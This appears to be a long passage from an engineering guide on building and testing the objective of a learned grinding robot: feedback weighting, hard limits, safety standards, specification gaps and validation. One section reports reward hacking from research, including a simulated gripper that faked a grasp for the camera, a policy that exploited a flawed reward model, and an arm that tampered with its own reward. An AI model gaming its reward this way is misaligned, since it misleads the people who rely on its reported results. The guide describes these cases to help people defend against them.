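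Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that assuming too high a β can badly damage what the robot learns. They recommend fitting β to real data for each kind of feedback. An illustrative calculation shows why. Suppose the engineer thinks the weight on edge loss is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1 per tenth of a millimetre, and the weight on time is 0.5 per minute. The grinder gives three demonstrations by guiding a stiff robot arm. Each time she ends up with the quick pass, which takes 2 minutes and loses 2 tenths. She then compares three pairs of finished fittings. In each pair, one took 2 minutes and lost 2.5 tenths, and the other took 4 minutes and lost 0.5 tenths. She picks the slower one every time.

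| β for the demonstrations | β for the comparisons | Probability that the weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 69% |

If her demonstrations and her choices are given the same β, the clumsy demonstrations outweigh the considered choices. To estimate each β, the engineer can give her a few tasks with an agreed right answer, such as removing exactly 0.1 mm, and measure her error with each method.

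Multiplying also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If the grinder mistakes a bright surface for a sound one, her interview, corrections and comparisons will all contain the same error, so their agreement proves little.

Experiments on whether several methods beat one have given mixed results. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022), a simulated person gave a robot six inputs. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences worked better than six inputs of one kind or three each of two kinds. Mehta and Losey then had 15 people teach a real robot arm, with five people on each of three tasks. Their method beat two of its three rivals on every task, but it clearly beat the third, a form of behaviour cloning with corrections, on only one.

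*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest direct comparison, testing six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. No kind was best everywhere. Averaging what the robot learned from all six matched the best single kind in one environment, but in another it did no better than the average single kind. Descriptions, which give a score to a whole group of similar situations, generally did well. This is encouraging for interviews, because a description resembles an interview finding with a number attached. However, a program calculated those numbers from the true reward, which a human grinder can't do.

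The content and timing of corrections may provide different kinds of evidence. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people. What people changed indicated their goal better than the robot's behaviour just before the correction did, but that behaviour helped predict when they would step in. The foundry could therefore use the content of the grinder's corrections to adjust the weights, and their timing to draft rules for when the robot should ask for help.

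Whatever mix of evidence the engineer uses, the early recordings should stay in the calculation. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) warns that when training moves from demonstrations to comparisons, the robot may forget or never use information that only the demonstrations contained. The engineer can check for this by testing whether the final weights still rank the grinder's good recordings above her bad ones.

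### Cost, limit, test or question

The engineer can sort each finding by asking what should happen when it conflicts with something else:

- If the plant would accept a little more of it in return for a benefit, it is a cost term. Belt time is an example.
- If crossing a line could injure someone or do damage that nobody can repair or detect, it is a hard limit.
- If someone can check it on the finished part, and how the robot got there doesn't matter, it is an acceptance test.
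- If the right action depends on something the robot can't sense, or on a decision it has no authority to make, it is a rule for stopping or asking.

Some findings need more than one entry. Heat, for example, needs both a hard temperature limit and the rule about asking for a new belt.

People tend to state more prohibitions than they will stand by. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019) asked 31 people to draw traffic rules for a transport robot on a factory map. Each drew 21 rules on average, including one-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. They then chose between two routes up to 20 times, and could see how long each route took and which rules it broke.

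Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one route that broke their original rules. Obeying every original rule made the robot's journeys 81% longer on average than having no rules, and revising the rules to reflect the participants' choices reduced this to 55%. For each rule, Wilde and colleagues estimated the time saving that would justify breaking it. Where the choices left a range of possible values, they used the highest, so the robot kept to a rule unless the person had shown otherwise. The same caution makes sense in a plant. However, the revised rules made the robot's routes less predictable, which matters where people walk. Most of the participants were also from an engineering faculty and did not run a factory.

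Wilde and colleagues did not assign numerical penalties to mandatory rules, such as safety regulations. A robot will accept a penalty whenever the benefit is large enough. Suppose the foundry sets a penalty of 100 for injuring a hand, and a shortcut past the operator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that injury. The expected penalty is 0.1. If the shortcut saves 15 seconds, it is worth 0.125 at the usual 0.5 per minute, so the robot takes it. A penalty of a million would prevent this shortcut, but a learned policy only approximately optimises its objective, and later corrections can change the weights. A separate safety system that the learning process can't alter is a better way to enforce the limit.

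Every hard limit also needs a safe response for when the robot reaches it. At the belt, the robot should lift the casting away before stopping, because a casting held against a moving belt keeps losing metal.

### Where safety limits come from

The grinder's habits are poor evidence of what is safe. If her way of clearing a jam had a 5% chance of injuring her each year, she would have a 36% chance of working for twenty years without injury. But she is an excellent source of information about near misses, so risk assessors should ask her about them.

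A risk assessment covers everyone who comes near the machine, including those who clean it, change its belts and free jammed castings. For each task, the assessors list what could cause harm, how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. They then remove the hazard if they can, guard against it if they can't, and rely on warnings and training only for any remaining risk.

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers robot applications and cells, including hazards that come from the application, such as machining, so it applies to the foundry's belt, guards and gripper. Part 2 does not cover noise (ISO, 2025), so a foundry with a loud belt has to deal with that separately. According to OEM Magazine, the 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011. It spells out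 previously implied requirements for safety-related control systems, adds cybersecurity, and incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the formerly separate guidance on working alongside robots.

Part 2 also limits how hard a robot may touch a person where there is no fence between them. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, explains that the limits differ for a body part that is trapped and one that is pushed but can move away. Force limits matter most for broad or padded surfaces, and pressure limits matter most for sharp ones. If a casting presses on a person with a force of 28 newtons, the pressure is 0.14 newtons per square millimetre when the contact area is 200 square millimetres, but 7, or fifty times as much, on a 4-square-millimetre edge.

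These limits apply to contact between the robot and a person. The grinder's 28-newton limit is on the force of the casting against the belt, and it protects the fitting, not people. No limit on the robot's force makes a running belt safe to touch, so the foundry still needs a guard.

On 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace Directive 2006/42/EC as the European Union's law on machine safety (Northern Ireland Assembly note). A foundry ordering a robot cell in December 2026 should ask its supplier which of the two the cell will meet.

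An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the amendment moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, which becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the rules for high-risk AI embedded in products apply from 2 August 2028. The foundry can simplify its position under these rules by giving the learned policy no safety function. A guard-door switch that uses no machine learning can stop the cell instead.

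Jeon and colleagues similarly argue that, for robots that adapt to their users, designers of safety-critical systems may need to fix some constraints before adaptation begins.

### When the grinder says one thing and does another

The grinder in our example said in her interview, "Never go back over the thin edge," but the recordings show her making a second pass over it on 9 of 40 fittings. The robot will leave some seams unfinished if the engineer relies only on the interview, and it may grind edges twice for no reason if the engineer relies only on the recordings.

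The scans help explain the difference. On seven of the nine fittings, more than 0.1 mm of the casting seam remained after the first pass. Her second pass on these was light, never above 8 newtons, and the total edge loss stayed under 0.1 mm. The other two fittings had no seam left after the first pass. Both came from the last hour of her shift, and each lost about 0.25 mm at the edge.

When the engineer shows her the film, she says the rule is what she tells beginners, who press too hard. She says she goes back herself if she can feel some seam, and she calls the two late passes mistakes. She could be inventing this explanation after the fact, so the engineer tests it on her next 30 fittings. After the first pass, the scans show a seam of more than 0.1 mm on six of them, and she goes back over only those six. The engineer then gives her ten pairs of scrap fittings without telling her how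 the robot ground them. In nine pairs, she prefers the fitting with a light second pass to the one with some seam left.

The robot may therefore make a second pass, at no more than 8 newtons, where more than 0.1 mm of seam remains. If the seam is still there afterwards, the robot sets the fitting aside and asks what to do. For now, the engineer treats this rule as a limit instead of a penalty because there are few examples of second passes and removing metal can't be undone.

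The answer would be different for a safety rule. If she said never to reach past the guard but the camera showed her doing it, the rule would still apply, and the foundry would need to find out why she had to reach.

### The completed grinding objective

The table below combines the foundry's findings. All entries are illustrative. Each entry's owner is responsible for it and must approve any change to it. Confidence is high if the entry comes from the drawing or the risk assessment, medium if at least two kinds of evidence support it, and low if only one does.

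| Part | Feature or event | Value or rule | Source | Confidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Time on the belt | 0.5 per minute | Recordings, comparisons | Medium | Production manager |
| Cost | Metal lost at the thin edge | 1 per 0.1 mm | Recordings, comparisons | Medium | Process engineer |
| Hard limit (safety) | Guard door | Robot and belt run only with it closed and nobody inside | Risk assessment | High | Safety engineer |
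| Hard limit (process) | Contact force | At most 28 N, with up to 40 N only after trials on scrap | Recordings | Low | Process engineer |
| Hard limit (process) | Surface temperature | At most 180 °C | Interview, cut-up test parts | Medium | Quality engineer |
| Hard limit (process) | Second pass over the thin edge | At most 8 N, and only where more than 0.1 mm of seam remains | Recordings, interview, comparisons | Medium | Lead grinder |
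| Acceptance test | Dimensions | Within ±0.3 mm | Drawing | High | Quality engineer |
| Acceptance test | Roughness | At most 0.8 micrometres | Drawing | High | Quality engineer |
| Acceptance test | Look and feel | Matches the boundary sample, with no burr; scratches allowed on the painted face | Interviews, inspectors' trial | Medium | Chief inspector |
| Stop | Belt tears | Lift off and stop the belt | Risk assessment | High | Safety engineer |
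| Ask | Temperature rise per 0.1 mm removed | Lift off and ask for a new belt if it doubles | Interview, recordings | Medium | Lead grinder |
| Ask | Seam after a second pass | Set the fitting aside if more than 0.1 mm remains | Interview | Low | Lead grinder |
| Ask | Crack or cavity in the casting | Lift off and ask | Interview | Low | Shift supervisor |
| Ask | Burnt smell from the belt | Operator checks every 20 fittings | Interview | Low | Shift supervisor |

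If entries conflict, the safety limits come first, followed by the process limits and the acceptance tests. The robot uses the cost function only to choose among ways of working that satisfy all of these. If it can't find one, it requests guidance.

The grinder's habit of reducing the force from 20 to 8 newtons in the last 5 mm isn't in the table because it is part of the policy, not the objective. The robot starts with this habit but may replace it with a better way of protecting the edge. The engineer should also write at the top of the document which casting, belt type and robot it applies to.

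## How gaps in the objective cause danger and waste

The foundry's written objective has fourteen entries, but they cover only what somebody noticed and mentioned or what a sensor recorded. If an entry is missing or wrong, the robot may injure an operator, burn a casting, or spend hours on unnecessary grinding.

### Six kinds of gap

A specification gap can arise in at least six ways. The examples are illustrative.

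| Gap | Example at the foundry | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | Nothing in the objective refers to temperature | The robot presses harder to save time and burns the metal |
| Poor stand-in for quality | The roughness gauge reads only one spot | The robot polishes that spot and leaves the rest rough |
| Wrong trade-off | The weight on edge loss is too low | Quick passes thin the edge |
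| Limit nobody stated | No grinder would set a hot casting down in a tray of grinding dust, so nobody forbade it | The dust catches fire |
| Condition absent from the teaching | Every recorded casting was dry, and a wet one slips in the gripper | The robot carries on with its usual motion |
| No rule for stopping | The belt glazes and the seam stops coming off | The robot keeps rubbing and overheats the casting |

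Weights don't have to be exact. If the penalty is 0.5 for each minute and w for each tenth of a millimetre lost at the edge, the total is 1 + 2w for the quick pass, 1.5 + 0.5w for the careful pass and 3 + 0.1w for the slow pass. The careful pass has the lowest penalty for any w between about 0.33 and 3.75, so the foundry's weight of 1 could be wrong by a factor of almost three in either direction without changing the robot's choice. The robot would choose the quick pass and thin the edges if w were below that range, and would spend three extra minutes on the slow pass to save 0.04 mm if w were above it.

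People rarely state limits they would never think of crossing, so a robot's objective can lack them. In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained policies in simulation to fit pegs and thread nuts, with a penalty for pressing harder than a set force, and then tested them on a real arm. With the penalty, the peg went in on 84% of trials. Without it, the peg went in on 64% or 71%, depending on how stiff the arm was. With 45 trials per version, the smaller difference could be chance. The nut result is clearer, because the nut always slipped out of the gripper without the penalty.

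A springy arm still needs a force limit. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) points out that low stiffness can't keep the force down if the policy commands a position far beyond the surface. For example, an arm with a stiffness of only 200 newtons per metre pushes with 40 newtons if its target is 20 cm inside the casting.

Stopping rules often refer only to the shape of the part. The belt-grinding robot in *DecompGrind* (2026) continues until the contact surface is within a set distance of the planned one. With a glazed belt, it might never get that close. Running for a fixed time isn't much better, because the robot may stop too early or continue after the work is done. Noseworthy and colleagues trained their robot to predict when it had succeeded, which cut the delay by up to 66%.

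Simulations can also fail to show over-finishing. *RoboFin3D* (2026) simulates sanding through a thin coating, and the rendered surface changes until the coating is gone. Under the published formula, the surface then looks the same however long the sanding continues, so a robot trained only on those images would get no signal to stop.

Situations that the teaching didn't cover cause the most trouble when the robot copies actions. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a study of how policies recover from mistakes, describes a policy that failed to pick up a bowl and then moved its empty gripper to the plate anyway. An objective that required the bowl to be on the plate would at least rate this as a failure, but a policy that only copies actions has no objective to check its result against.

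### How saving time burns metal

Suppose an early draft of the foundry's objective counted only time and material removed. *Acoustic Feedback for Closed-Loop Force Control in Robotic Grinding* (2026) uses Preston's relation, a standard approximation for how fast an abrasive removes metal:

removal rate = k × force × speed

The speed is that of the belt against the casting, and k depends on the metal and the condition of the abrasive. Friction produces heat in a similar way:

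frictional power = μ × force × speed

The friction coefficient, μ, is the drag along the belt divided by the force pressing the casting against it. The table uses μ = 0.5 and illustrative settings that all remove the same amount of metal. The draft's time penalty is still 0.5 per minute.

| Force | Belt speed | Time | Cost under the draft | Frictional power | Total heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
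| 20 N | 20 m/s | 60 s | 0.50 | 200 W | 12 kJ |
| 40 N | 20 m/s | 30 s | 0.25 | 400 W | 12 kJ |
| 80 N | 20 m/s | 15 s | 0.13 | 800 W | 12 kJ |
| 28 N | 40 m/s | 21 s | 0.18 | 560 W | 12 kJ |

Each pass produces the same total heat, because removal and friction both depend on force times speed. But a harder pass produces it faster, so the heat has less time to spread into the rest of the casting. In a simple model of a thick block heated at its surface, the temperature rise is proportional to the power times the square root of the time. Doubling the power and halving the time therefore multiplies the rise by 2/√2, or about 1.4. If the 20-newton pass heats the surface from 20 °C to 150 °C, the 40-newton pass heats it to about 204 °C, above the foundry's limit of 180 °C. The thin edge would probably get even hotter, because it has less metal behind it to absorb the heat.

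Under the draft, every increase in force lowers the cost, so the robot would press as hard as its arm and the belt allowed. A limit of 28 newtons would not solve this if the robot also controlled the belt's speed, because it could run the belt faster, as in the last row. A temperature limit would solve it, provided the sensor works.

The formulas also explain the grinder's rule about heat without progress. Dividing the second by the first gives μ/k, the heat produced for each unit of metal removed. As the belt glazes, k falls, and unless μ falls in proportion, removing the same amount of metal produces more heat. A robot rewarded for fast removal would respond by pressing harder, the beginner's mistake she described.

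### When optimising makes things worse

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot's objective includes only some of these attributes, and limited resources prevent it from increasing every attribute indefinitely. The paper proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. As long as an omitted attribute is above that minimum, the robot can give up some of it to get more of something in its objective.

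A simplified version of their example applies to grinding. Suppose the foundry scores pace, p, and the soundness of the metal, q, each from 0 to 10, and values the total, p + q. Limited resources mean that p² + q² can't exceed 100. The robot's objective is p alone.

| Stage | Pace | Soundness | Value to the foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Early training | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Later training | 8 | 6 | 14 |
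| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The foundry benefits at first because the robot works much faster with a small loss of soundness. By the end, the foundry is worse off than at the start. A manager who reviewed only the early results would think the objective was fine.

Their main theorem is stronger. It says that the value to the person eventually falls below any level you choose, under these conditions:

- The robot keeps the same incomplete objective and pursues it to the limit.
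- Changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person. Diminishing returns on every attribute, along with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do that much harm.

The third condition limits what the theorem implies for an ordinary fitting, since the worst the robot can do to the part is turn it into scrap, which has a known price. Harm to people or to an aircraft isn't bounded in this way. Real training also stops well short of the limit, and the theorem doesn't establish how soon the losses begin, so the foundry can't use it to work out how many practice runs are safe. It is still a good reason to distrust a fixed, incomplete objective under heavy optimisation.

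Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two precautions help. The first is for the robot to leave unchanged any attributes that the objective omits, so that it can pursue a suitable objective without doing hidden harm. This is difficult in practice because nobody has a complete list of those attributes. The second is to revise the objective regularly to include whatever matters most at the time, which works if the robot wastes nothing and changes things slowly between revisions. The foundry can approximate both by starting from the grinder's own settings, allowing small changes, and measuring the parts thoroughly before allowing more.

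Flawed predictions cause a similar problem for a robot that plans with a simulation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when there are many policies to choose from, an imperfect simulation will almost always rank some worse policy above a better one. For a less strict version of the problem, it derives a planning horizon short enough to be safe. This is another reason to grind in short passes and scan again after each.

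### Robots that exploited a flawed reward

Engineers have seen robots exploit flawed rewards in laboratories and simulations. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people compared pairs of video clips to teach a simulated gripper to grasp objects. The gripper learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The same could happen at the foundry if the grinder compared fittings using photographs taken from only one side.

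Many developers now use a learned reward model, which scores video of a robot on how well the robot followed an instruction. *Robometer* (2026), which introduces one such model, found that a rival called RoboReward often gave its top score to a robot that picked up the wrong object. Training with Robometer raised a real robot's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward.

Robometer has a similar weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the developers of HIL-SERL, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They used Robometer's score as the reward in some training runs and the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened in others. They then tested the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

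| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With Robometer, the success rate rose but wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled, which an engineer who checked only the success rate would have missed. The robot, task and training method were the same in both cases, so the reward is the likely cause. RoboReward produced the same pattern in simulation.

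Robometer also looked accurate by the usual test. Given one successful run and one failed run, it scored the successful one higher 85% of the time. When the failed run had opened the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failed runs achieved almost nothing and were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula much like the choice model. When training also penalises departures from the original policy, the new frequency of each outcome is proportional to its old frequency × exp(score/τ), where a larger τ means a stronger penalty. For example, with τ = 1, a robot might start with 17% successes scoring 0.8, 14% wrong drawers scoring 0.7 and 69% other failures scoring 0.1. Training would change these to about 27%, 20% and 54%. Wrong drawers become more common even though they score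 lower than successes, because they replace failures that score much lower.

A camera-based judge of finished fittings could have the same weakness. It might tell ground castings from unground ones very accurately but score a burned, shiny surface as highly as a sound one.

A robot may discover some exploits only by accident. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated arm that could tamper with its own reward by staying in one small region. Random movements were very unlikely to reveal this, but a standard learning algorithm consistently discovered it when a normal target happened to lie in that region. The experiment shows that a robot can behave well for a long time before it finds such a flaw, though it doesn't show how common these flaws are, because the researchers planted this one.

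### Damage that nobody can see

The worst result of a gap in a grinding robot's objective could appear years later, when a part breaks in service. Two aircraft accidents show the danger of hidden machining damage, though neither investigation blamed a robot.

In July 1996, an engine on a Delta Air Lines MD-88 broke apart during take-off at Pensacola, Florida. Debris entered the cabin, killing two passengers and seriously injuring two more. In its 1998 report, *Uncontained Engine Failure Delta Air Lines Flight 1288 McDonnell Douglas MD-88, N927DA*, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a drill had broken or worn out while the manufacturer was making a hole in the engine's fan hub. This altered the metal's structure, and cracks began to grow almost as soon as the hub entered service.

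The manufacturer had inspected the hole with an etching method that could reveal the damage. The inspectors passed it because it didn't look like any of their pictures of rejectable holes. Not matching those pictures was a poor test of whether the metal was sound, and a robot that used the same test would have passed the hub too. The NTSB expected new pictures to help but warned that there might be other rejectable conditions nobody had identified.

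The other accident involved grinding. In August 2023, the left main landing gear of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 collapsed after touchdown in California. None of the 112 people on board was hurt. The touchdown was firm but within limits, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The final report, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Maintenance Error Led to Alaska 737 Gear Collapse*, attributes the collapse to maintenance workers grinding a steel pin excessively during a 2018 overhaul. The heat damaged the metal under the pin's chromium plating, and the pin broke 4,710 landings later. Most inspection methods for such pins are designed to find cracks, so they can't detect heat damage before a crack forms.

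In *Grinding Fatigue* (2025), a Cutting Tool Engineering columnist doubts that grinding was the main cause. He cites tests on a different steel in which the stress it could withstand indefinitely fell from 703 megapascals after gentle grinding to 483 after moderate heat damage and 428 after severe damage. He thinks the damage to the pin was milder than either. It might have halved the pin's life, but he expects the designers' safety margin to cover that. He also says that if such damage were enough to break a pin, more pins should have failed.

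Mueller, Meadows and colleagues (2025), in *NTSB Investigations of High-Strength Steel Landing Gear Components Fracturing from Fatigue*, report that the agency has investigated multiple accidents in which landing-gear pins broke where grinding had burned them. That weakens his argument about frequency, although the evidence comes from the same agency and doesn't establish how much the grinding heat contributed to this accident. The acceptance test for any fitting that carries a critical load still has to check for heat damage as well as size and finish.

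### Injuries and fires

Gaps in the objective can also lead to injuries near the robot. If the foundry used a grinding disc instead of a belt, an objective that rewarded fast removal could favour running the disc too fast. The stress in a spinning disc rises with the square of its speed, so running it 20% above its rated speed increases the stress by 44%, and it may burst. Grinding also throws sparks, which can ignite fine metal dust. Maier, Rupenyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Self-Optimizing Grinding Machines using Gaussian Process Models and Constrained Bayesian Optimization* that heat can ignite grinding oil too. On their machine, burns appeared on the parts at lower temperatures than the oil needed to ignite, so the limit that protected the parts also guarded against oil fires. That limit would not prevent every fire, since a spark can ignite dust while the part is cool.

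*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot-related accidents in severe injury reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, about three-quarters of the claims involved collaborative arms in a workspace shared with people. These figures are counts rather than rates per robot, so they don't prove that shared workspaces are more dangerous.

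None of these sources traces an accident to an objective that a robot learned from people. This is only weak evidence that learned objectives are safe, because accident records are poor at identifying causes. Claims Journal (2019) quotes the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) as saying that robot injuries lack standard classification codes. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* reports that investigators in Washington State look for cases by searching injury data for keywords. A report that a robot crushed a hand may not show whether the cause was a faulty guard, a bad sensor or a missing limit. Whenever someone is hurt or nearly hurt, the foundry should therefore keep the sensor logs and the version of the objective that was running.

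### Waste

Gaps in the objective probably cause waste more often than injury, and the waste can continue for months because nothing dramatic draws attention to it. It includes scrap, rework, over-finishing, worn abrasives and needlessly slow work. Published data on scrap rarely include the cause, so there is no reliable figure for how much comes from bad objectives.

A poor acceptance test can cause a lot of rework. If the foundry's inspectors rejected sound fittings at the 35% rate in See's study, the robot would regrind 350 of every 1,000, which would take 17.5 hours of belt time at three minutes each.

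Maier and colleagues give unusually detailed costs for abrasives. Their algorithm chose the cutting speed and feed rate for a machine that grinds hard metal cutting inserts, subject to limits on temperature and roughness. The cost included grinding time and dressing (renewing the wheel's surface). The best setting they tested used a feed rate of 11.7 mm per minute, with dressing after every 7.5 inserts.

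Their cost formula shows what would happen if the objective left out dressing. In their cost units, grinding time costs 0.64 per insert at the best setting and 0.19 at the fastest feed they allowed, 40 mm per minute. Minimizing grinding time alone would therefore mean using the fastest feed. But if the wheel then needed dressing after every insert, the total cost would rise from 0.78 to 1.24.

Too much caution also costs money. The table gives the lowest predicted cost for different levels of certainty that the machine would meet each limit.

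| Minimum probability of meeting each limit | Predicted cost per insert |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 |
| 84.1% | 0.83 |
| 97.7% | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 1.08 |

Raising certainty from 50% to 99.9% adds about 38% to the predicted cost. Maier and colleagues say that many aircraft parts will need high certainty, while a maker of disposable products might accept less. If the foundry applied its strictest limits to every fitting, it would pay for certainty that some customers don't need.

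### When the objective is not to blame

Many roboticists would say that robots fail mostly because of poor perception or handling of objects, and recent studies support them. In *TiPToP*, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) traced their system's failures to individual components and found that most came from unstable grasps. Experts who reviewed videos for *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) also found that failed grasps were the most common error. In *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026), an earlier version of the system failed in 231 of 352 simulated attempts, mostly because of handling and perception problems.

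This is good evidence about what goes wrong when a robot moves household objects, but weaker evidence about grinding, because the goals in those studies were easy to state and check. Packing a snack in a lunchbox, for example, requires little tacit knowledge. These studies also count a run as a failure only if it misses the stated goal, so they would not detect a fault in the goal itself. They would count a burned casting with the right dimensions as a success. The foundry will probably see more dropped castings than burned ones at first, but the burned ones may do more harm because they are harder to notice and may reach the customer.

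To find out which kind of fault occurred, the engineer can use the objective to score both the bad run and one of the grinder's good runs, then compare the scores. The scores should be based on independent measurements of the parts, because a faulty sensor can make a bad run look good in the robot's own log.

| What the comparison shows | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The objective rates the bad run as good as the grinder's, or better | The objective |
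| The objective rates it worse, but the robot's sensors recorded a good run | Perception |
| The sensors were right, but the arm did not do what the policy commanded | Control |
| Sensing and control both worked, but the policy chose a worse action | Training or planning |

Suppose the robot burned a fitting with the 50-newton press described earlier. If the objective counts only time and edge loss, that press gets a penalty of 1 and the grinder's careful pass gets 2. The robot correctly chose the lower penalty, so a better camera or more practice would not help. If the robot drops the casting instead, the run counts as a failure under the objective, and the engineer should look at the gripper.

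A controlled comparison, like the one in the drawer experiment, gives stronger evidence. The foundry could run a smaller version on scrap, training one copy of the policy on the camera's inspection results and another on full measurements of each part. If both copies burn castings, the camera-based training signal is probably not the cause. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends simpler checks, such as confirming that the robot's sensor readings are correct and that its actions match its commands.

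Some failures have more than one cause. In 79% of the failed attempts in *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation*, the robot stopped before its time ran out, in some cases because it wrongly reported success. These false reports were perception errors, but a separate acceptance test could have caught them. If dust covers the foundry's infrared camera and the robot burns a casting, the dirty camera is one cause. Another is a gap in the objective, which has no rule that the robot must stop when the temperature reading is unreliable.

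## Testing for gaps before the robot is put to work

The foundry can look for gaps before the robot grinds anything for a customer. Some tests reuse verdicts and recordings that the engineer already has, while the most demanding one takes hundreds of castings. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest castings, because finding a gap on a computer doesn't use any up. The foundry's figures are again illustrative.

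### Predicting verdicts the engineer held back

The engineer sets aside some of the grinder's comparisons, estimates the weights from the rest, and counts how often those weights give the better score to the fitting she preferred in the comparisons set aside. The engineer has to set aside every comparison involving certain fittings, not just individual pairs. If the grinder has ranked A above B and B above C, her preference for A over C follows from those answers, so it doesn't test the weights.

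Suppose the objective matches the expert's verdicts on 48 of 60 new pairs, or 80%. To estimate the highest match rate any objective could reach, the engineer shows her 60 other pairs twice, and she repeats her verdict on 54 of them, or 90%. A perfect objective could score slightly above 90%, because a slip in either of her two verdicts can make them disagree, while the objective is compared with only one verdict per pair. It would match about 95% of her verdicts if she slips equally often on every pair, and about 90% if all her slips come from pairs she can't tell apart.

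The objective therefore seems to fall 10 to 15 points short, but the samples are small. The 95% confidence intervals are 68% to 88% for the objective's matches and 80% to 95% for her repeats. The difference between the two rates is 10 points, give or take 13, so it could be due to chance. With four times as many pairs and the same percentages, the margin would shrink to about 6 points, and the difference would probably mean that the objective is missing something.

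The 12 mismatches may be more useful than the percentage. Suppose 40 of the 60 pairs included an obviously bad fitting, and the objective got 38 of those right. It then got only 10 of the other 20 right, no better than chance. The engineer should ask the grinder about these pairs first, because De Witte and colleagues found that even an expert's own formula can leave something out.

This test can't find a defect that the grinder doesn't notice. It also covers only the kinds of fitting that somebody has already made, and a robot that optimises the objective may produce new kinds. Luo and colleagues, who ran the drawer experiment, cite a 2025 result by Fluri and others showing that a learned reward can predict well and still lead to a poor policy.

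### When no weights explain the expert

If the grinder's choices look almost random under every possible set of weights, the objective may lack a feature she cares about. To test for this, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate β, the consistency parameter in the choice model, along with the weights, whereas most methods fix it in advance. If β is low for every set of weights, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. They keep the overall size of the weights fixed, because doubling every weight and halving β would predict the same choices.

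Suppose the grinder always chooses between two options whose costs differ by 1 under the best weights the engineer can find. If she picks the lower-cost option with probability p, then β = ln(p/(1 − p)). The table compares three experts. The careless expert looks properly at one pair in ten and guesses on the rest.

| Expert | Picks the lower-cost option | Estimated β | Repeats her own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
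| Careful, and the objective is complete | 95% | 2.9 | 91% |
| Careful, but a feature is missing | 55% | 0.2 | 91% |
| Careless, and the objective is complete | 55% | 0.2 | 50% |

A missing feature and a careless expert produce the same β. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. Repeating pairs helps to distinguish a missing feature from carelessness, as the last column shows.

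Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's objective could refer to efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Ten of the 12 demonstrations meant to protect the laptop gave a high β and the right weights. The robot had no feature for distance from the person's body, and when participants tried to keep the cup away from themselves, β was low whatever the weights.

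The method sometimes failed when the participants were in a different position. Some motions that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that those participants were protecting the laptop. The same could happen at the foundry if the metal gets hot only on long passes. A penalty on time would then explain why the grinder lifts the casting off, and β would stay high. The engineer needs some short, hot passes and some long, cool ones to tell whether the grinder is responding to heat or time.

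For corrections, Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push, u, with the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

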